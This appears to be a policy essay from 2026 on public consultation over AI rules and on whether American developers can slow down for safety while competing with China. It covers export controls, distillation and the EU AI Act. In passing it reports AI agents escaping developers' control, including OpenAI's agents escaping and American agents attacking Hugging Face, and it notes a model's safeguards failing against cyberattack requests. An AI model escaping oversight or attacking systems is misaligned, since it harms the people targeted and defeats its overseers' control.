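In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded ten teams to test ways of consulting the public, such as deliberative polls. The teams produced prototypes and could only advise. OpenAI then set up a Collective Alignment team to build the public's views into its products, OODA Loop reported.

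That team then tested the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people who could read English, spread across 19 countries with a third in the United States, reviewed between 5 and 20 questions each. The questions had no obviously right answer, and participants ranked four possible replies to each one and gave reasons. OpenAI had one of its models rank the same replies according to the Model Spec and compared the two rankings, so participants did not have to read the document.

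People agreed with the ranking model about 80% of the time, and OpenAI concluded that they largely agree with the Model Spec. But OpenAI had earlier trained the model on data about human preferences, which weakens this evidence. That training may partly explain why the model matched people's rankings, regardless of what the Model Spec says.

Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers turned them into proposed changes, and an internal review accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI promised to include the accepted changes in the next version, which makes this the clearest case of a consultation changing a developer's rules. But OpenAI admits it never asked participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

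The reviewers also asked whether more permissive rules could allow mass manipulation. Participants had judged each reply separately, without considering what would happen if a model gave millions of people similar political messages. Following the public's preferences therefore doesn't always make a model safer, especially if the public hasn't had a chance to consider the risks.

OpenAI continued this work in January 2026 with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset that records the values behind people's rankings, so that others can see why a crowd preferred one reply. OpenAI has also trained models to show beneficial traits that its own researchers picked. It says that the wider choice of values "requires societal deliberation and collective input", but that deliberation hasn't delayed training so far.

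### Forums on chatbots and agents

Meta's Community Forums give people more time to think. The company runs them with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which uses a method called deliberative polling. A representative sample of people reads balanced material, talks in small groups and questions experts before researchers record their considered views.

The 2023 forum on generative AI had 1,545 participants, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. Democracy Technologies reported that they considered what principles should guide how chatbots give advice and how they interact with people. A later forum discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Alice Siu, who helps lead the Stanford lab, reports in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that participants accepted many uses of chatbots as long as people were properly informed.

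Meta does not have to follow the forums' advice, and the forums missed at least one serious problem. Nearly two years after Meta asked a forum of 1,545 people how chatbots should interact with humans, its guidelines still let chatbots flirt with children. Meta acted only after Reuters exposed the guidelines, so the news report evidently had more effect on this issue than the forum did.

In November 2025 the Stanford lab organised a forum for Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. It had 503 participants in the United States and India and focused on how people should use AI agents and where they see the most value in them, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. Participants liked agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more willing if an agent protected their privacy and asked for final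 approval. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* says that academics and nonprofits checked the briefing material for balance, which is a safeguard against a company's slant. But neither Meta nor Stanford names a product that any of the companies changed because of the forum. Cohere's Joelle Pineau said the findings "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which are security, privacy and safeguards. That may be true, but a company learns little about how to change from findings that support what it was already doing. Stanford planned another forum for 2026, with more companies.

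### Questions about testing and speed

The 2023 exercise with Anthropic didn't let participants make decisions about how to build AI. Moderators deleted the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a constitution wouldn't enable the model to do so. A participant could have proposed that Anthropic test every model for six months, but nobody can rewrite that proposal as an instruction to choose one response over another.

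In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI surveyed roughly 1,000 Americans about which AI risks mattered most. The answers could help a company decide what to test for, but not how long to test or when to stop.

The other was a survey by Anthropic (2026), for which YouGov polled 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. When asked to pick the three best ways to make AI benefit humanity, 47% chose holding companies legally liable for harm, 44% putting safety before growth, 29% independent watchdogs with real power, and 27% slowing development for safety. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how to develop and use the technology.

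When Anthropic published these results in June 2026, it pointed to its proposals for compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. That was reasonable, since 71% of respondents wanted government involvement, but Anthropic didn't name anything it would do differently. It had finished collecting the answers in December, two months before it dropped its own pledge to pause, and the survey doesn't seem to have made that decision any harder.

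Anthropic also used an AI interviewer to ask roughly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. Anthropic says such interviews "help shape how we build Claude". But Claude's users don't represent the public well, because people who distrust AI companies are less likely to use Claude.

Meanwhile, executives are deciding how much risk is acceptable. Austin quotes Altman explaining why OpenAI's safeguards are less strict than Anthropic's: "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Many people might agree, depending on how bad those things are. This question would suit the assembly Landemore proposes, but no developer has put it to a representative group and let the answer decide its release dates.

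Public opinion may still affect these decisions in other ways. When OpenAI paused some training in September 2026, a spokesperson said "People want to know AI is being developed safely" (Associated Press, *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026). But OpenAI's agents had just escaped again, which is a simpler explanation for the pause.

### Market research or a first step

The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, says OpenAI's grant programme looks like "market research masquerading as a public good". It argues that OpenAI asked how AI could improve democracy instead of how to make its own AI development democratic, and that the grants were unconnected to release decisions. It also thinks participants in Anthropic's exercise knew too little, citing statements such as "AI should be more convenient".

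Calling these consultations market research is a little unfair. Market research is normally private and aimed at likely customers, whereas Huang and colleagues published their data, and Anthropic's survey included people who never use AI and reported their distrust of companies like Anthropic. But the company still chose the question and kept control of the decision, as in market research.

Siu defends the forums, arguing that deliberation makes people better informed and raises issues that a company's own staff may miss. But she accepts that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants policymakers to give companies reasons to use such forums. Ovadya and colleagues say that the early exercises, though imperfect, build the knowledge and capacity for more ambitious ones.

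If they are right, the public's power should grow as companies gain experience. The exercises have grown from 1,002 people in 2023 to 51,993 in Anthropic's survey, but none has risen above Level 1. Three years is a short time for an institution to develop, though AI changes a lot in that time.

### Binding a company to an expensive answer

Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said in remarks published by the company that every frontier developer faces commercial and competitive pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He therefore wants critics who are free of those pressures. An assembly with binding powers could overrule a company that critics can only try to persuade.

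An example with invented numbers shows why a developer would hesitate to promise to obey an assembly on testing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the assembly will demand a delay costing $10 billion. The promise then costs the developer $2 billion on average, probably far more than it would gain from easier recruitment. If the assembly may discuss only the chatbot's tone, a promise to obey it costs almost nothing.

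Competition therefore gives companies a reason to let the public make decisions that have little effect on their business, but only advise on those that have a large effect. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about social media posts, follows this pattern. Reinstating one post has little effect on Meta's business, and Ovadya and colleagues note that the board's rulings on individual posts are binding while its opinions on general policy aren't.

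A developer could make a promise harder to break by signing a contract to pay a penalty if it ignored the assembly. But if obeying would cost $10 billion, a $1 billion penalty wouldn't be enough, and few boards would agree to one above $10 billion.

A developer would lose less by waiting if its rivals had to wait too. Companies can consult the public jointly, as several did in the forum on agents when they put the same questions to the same people. The leading developers could each promise to follow a joint assembly's decision on testing, as long as the others did the same.

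Such a promise would carry the same antitrust risk as any other agreement to slow down, even if an assembly of randomly chosen citizens set the length of the delay. If Congress reduced that risk by having a public agency approve and enforce the assembly's decision, the assembly would get its power from the law, and a company could no longer withdraw when complying became too expensive.

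## Can one country steer developers that compete worldwide?

An American law can stop an American company from withdrawing when caution becomes expensive, but it has no force over a company in Beijing. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't.

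David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports. If American companies used up that lead on testing, a Chinese company could release an equally powerful model without the tests. Most Chinese developers let anyone download their best models. In July 2026 British and American government institutes tested one of these, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A criminal blocked by an American model's safeguards could use a Chinese model instead. America would have lost its lead to companies under an authoritarian government without becoming any safer.

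The last step of this objection goes too far. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were American, and American rules could have prevented that attack whatever China did. If the most capable models are the most likely to escape control, most of that risk currently comes from American companies. The objection is stronger for misuse, because a criminal needs only one careless supplier. Even then, hospitals and banks can use the few months before a comparable Chinese model arrives to repair their software.

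### A race inside a race

Landemore and Tang describe a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. Companies and officials argue against binding rules mainly by saying that China would win if America slowed down. Landemore and Tang therefore expect that ending the race between the two countries would take away the companies' best excuse.

If China stopped developing AI tomorrow, companies would lose an excuse but still have a motive to hurry, because OpenAI would lose customers to Anthropic by waiting. Congress would still have to pass a law, though it would find that easier. The nested races therefore explain legislators' hesitation better than the companies' hurry.

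Chinese developers use the same excuse. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote in September that slowing his own work would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on. He also said he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*.

Landemore and Tang think both races are stag hunts, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it were sure the other would too. But Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. A president who believed that literally would value a lone lead too highly to give it up, even if he were sure China would hold back.

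### What Europe can demand of foreign companies

A government can influence foreign companies by setting conditions for selling in its market. In 2023 Apple gave the iPhone a USB-C charging port everywhere, after the European Union required that port on phones sold there. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It requires a market too valuable to abandon, a regulator willing and able to enforce strict rules, and customers who can't easily move somewhere with looser ones. The company must also find it cheaper to make one version for the whole world than a separate one for Europe.

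Companies sometimes keep different versions for different markets. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft offered its main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish subsidiary's terms to its US terms, which put them beyond the law's reach.

Frontier developers have a reason to test once for all countries. Training is so expensive that they build one main model for the world, so a dangerous ability found by a test in Europe is also present in America. But they can easily release the model on different dates in different places. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after Britain and the United States, following questions from Ireland's privacy regulator.

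Suppose that delaying a model by six months would cost a developer $10 billion worldwide, with a fifth of the loss in Europe. If the EU required the delay, the developer would do better to delay only in Europe, losing $2 billion, and launch on time everywhere else. If the EU instead required a $50 million test, the developer would run it and sell the same tested model everywhere. The EU can therefore get models tested before they are sold worldwide much more easily than it can delay their launch outside Europe.

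The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since August 2025. Their developers must document how the models work and summarise the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risks, and it gives the developer further duties:

- test the model, including by attacking it;
- assess and reduce the risks;
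- protect the model from theft;
- report serious incidents.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum fine for a violation of SB 53.

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives developers a recognised way to show they are complying. Companies that don't sign it must still obey the Act. Developers that sign the safety and security chapter agree to write a safety framework, report each model's risks to the Commission and, in general, involve outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code, while Musk's xAI signed only that chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and no large Chinese developer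 was among the first signatories.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It didn't propose postponing the safety duties of frontier developers, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on sale in August 2025 into compliance.

There is little public evidence that the Act has changed what developers do outside Europe. Most of the leading American companies had safety frameworks before the Act's duties took effect. The most likely exception is xAI, which finished its framework within weeks of signing the code's safety chapter, but that framework was already overdue under a promise xAI had made at the Seoul summit. Companies send their reports on individual models to the Commission, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the code led to tests the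 companies would otherwise have skipped.

The United States could use the same method to protect its own companies. If Congress required every frontier model sold in America to pass the same tests, Chinese companies would gain no advantage there by skipping them. The law couldn't stop people from downloading open models, but it could apply to the cloud companies that run them for customers. American developers might still lose sales in other countries, and the law wouldn't slow Chinese research.

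### How much delay the lead could absorb

Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as the lead American companies have over authoritarian countries, above all China. The size of that lead depends on how one measures it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A Norwegian researcher found a gap of four to six months on tests with published questions and eight to ten on tests with secret ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Chinese developers may be training their models, perhaps unintentionally, to do well on the published questions.

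Percentages are less informative. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3%, the smallest on record. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that in late November the best American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model scored 47, which is 28% lower. The index's methods had recently changed and new American models had come out, so the 3% and 28% figures aren't directly comparable. Tom's Hardware thought the gap might grow to nine months.

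Trump has claimed a lead of at least a year, which is longer than these estimates. But American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months before release, and ChinaTalk adds about two months for this.

Much of the American lead over China comes from chips. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk, the think tank IFP estimates that this advantage should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. Chinese companies close roughly half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

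Export controls account for only part of the ratio, since American companies also have much more money to spend. If unrestricted sales let Chinese developers reduce the ratio from 16 to 4, the advantage from computing power would fall from 13 months to about 6.5, and distillation could erase most or all of what remained.

Sceptics point to Kimi K3, which is good evidence that Chinese developers got around the controls, but not that chips don't matter. Its developer, Moonshot, has only about 300 employees, but early assessments put the model level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and some researchers doubted that distillation alone could explain it. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, credited a talented team but also noted that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. On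 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using chips in data centres in other countries, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips.

IFP's estimate also implies roughly how much of its lead the American industry would lose by slowing down. Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. If the industry halved the computing power it used for research, it would lose about three months. If it cut research's share of its computing power from 66% to 20%, like the imaginary company in Dean and Larsen's example, it would lose about five and a half. Either loss would happen once, not every year, as long as computing power kept growing at the same rate on both sides.

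The real loss might be smaller because China would have less to copy. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader but slow down when the leader does. If American companies finished their models on time but delayed releasing each one by six months, Chinese companies would wait six months longer for new models to learn from, which would slow their own progress. For a while, the best American model on sale might be hardly better than the best Chinese one, but the American companies would still have better models in their laboratories.

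This reassurance would weaken if efforts to stop distillation succeeded. Anthropic thinks its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it doubts this will last. If the defences held, the American lead might grow towards 13 months, but each month of an American slowdown would then reduce that lead by more, because it would no longer do much to slow China.

A country that was seven months ahead could also stop development for six months and stay ahead, but it couldn't do so every year unless its rival slowed too. If AI begins to do most of the research on its successors, a country that stops may lose much more ground than the past relationship between computing power and progress would imply.

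### China's suspicion of a slowdown

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, the state-owned China Daily called the American executives' proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to The Business Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. China Daily compared the companies to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list. It also accused them of seeking favourable policies at home and trying to keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

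The suspicion that a slowdown is designed to keep China behind is understandable. In his essay, Amodei calls for tighter chip controls and says democracies should keep their lead as large as possible. China would have little reason to support a slowdown with that aim.

The editorial rejected Amodei's plan but did not dismiss his fears, and it called for the two countries to cooperate on dangers that neither could manage alone. The same day, a Chinese standards body published a new safety framework, which warned that AI was tending towards recursive self-improvement and might develop faster than people could control. In February, the newspaper had published *Superintelligence development* (2026), an article which argued that slowing down a little for safety was better than seeking quick success.

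China has slowed its own AI companies before. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that in 2023 they held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. The companies still have to submit many test results, mostly to show that a model respects Chinese censorship. The 2023 delay is strong evidence that Beijing can accept one, though it did so to protect its control over information. Kimi K3 would help with hacking, which suggests that regulators hadn't been as strict about that danger by July.

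They may do so later. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards throughout an AI system's life, from development onwards, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. On 16 November Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals that conflict with people's expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication. But *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that the essay doesn't call for a slowdown and may express only the journal's view. Meanwhile, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

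China's system relies on duties for developers, official standards and outside testing, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. These measures could make Chinese models safer, but they wouldn't let American inspectors observe a Chinese training run, and China hasn't proposed embedded evaluators.

### A coalition, an agreement or no restraint

According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares supply chains and denies advanced chips to adversaries. Its members could then use the time their lead gives them to work on safety, without having to trust Beijing.

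The difficulty is getting the coalition to slow down while it is ahead. When Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans keep finding new reasons to feel threatened. For example, they worry that China generates twice as much electricity as the US, although Chinese developers are short of chips rather than power. They also fear that Chinese researchers will return to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

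Congress could reduce this problem by deciding in advance how large a lead is enough. For instance, a law could require developers to spend longer on safety whenever a federal agency judged the American lead to be more than six months. Companies and officials would still argue about how to measure the lead, but they could no longer respond to every estimate by saying the lead must be larger.

An agreement with China would allow a longer slowdown, because neither side would have to use up a lead over the other. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, but Trump told reporters afterwards that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After meeting Xi again in November, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", without giving details. Persuasion's *We Need an International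 Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* goes much further, calling for governments to prohibit AI that is vastly more capable than people because nobody knows how to control it.

A ban would need inspections in both countries, and neither government has offered to let the other's inspectors into its companies. The incident channel is more modest but could help soon. If Chinese agents escaped as OpenAI's did, an early warning would let Americans defend themselves, and China would give up nothing by sending it.

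The two strategies conflict over chip exports. A coalition uses export controls to hold China back, while an agreement might have to offer China more chips in return for inspections. Trump has suggested that America could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, but he hasn't asked for safety measures in return. Such a sale would give up part of America's lead without gaining time to use it.

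Opponents of any restraint think both plans risk too much. Their argument has some force against a long American pause, but little against most rules legislators have passed or proposed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that such rules would affect the race so little that it isn't clear which side they would help. The estimates below support this, using a rough figure of a little over three months lost per doubling.

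| Safety measure | Ground lost to China |
|---|---|
| Publishing safety plans, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers | Almost none |
| Tests that use 1% of computing power | About a day and a half |
| Safety research that uses 10% of computing power | About two weeks |
| Holding finished models for six months | Little in research, but possibly a lot in sales |
| Cutting capability research from 66% of computing power to 20% | About five and a half months |
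| Stopping all training | Up to a month for every month |

The first three would not use up the lead, even if it is only four months, the smallest gap that Epoch AI has recorded. An elected government could therefore require them without China's consent or much confidence about the size of the lead. The last two could use up most of the lead, so they depend far more on an agreement or on evidence that Chinese developers would slow down as well.

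Protecting models from theft and copying should widen America's lead over China. This protection also makes it harder for criminals to obtain a version without safeguards. But Anthropic's measures against distillation may cost it 5–7% of its revenue, so a company that acted alone would pay for a benefit that its rivals share. A law that required the same protection from every American developer would spread that cost without helping China catch up.
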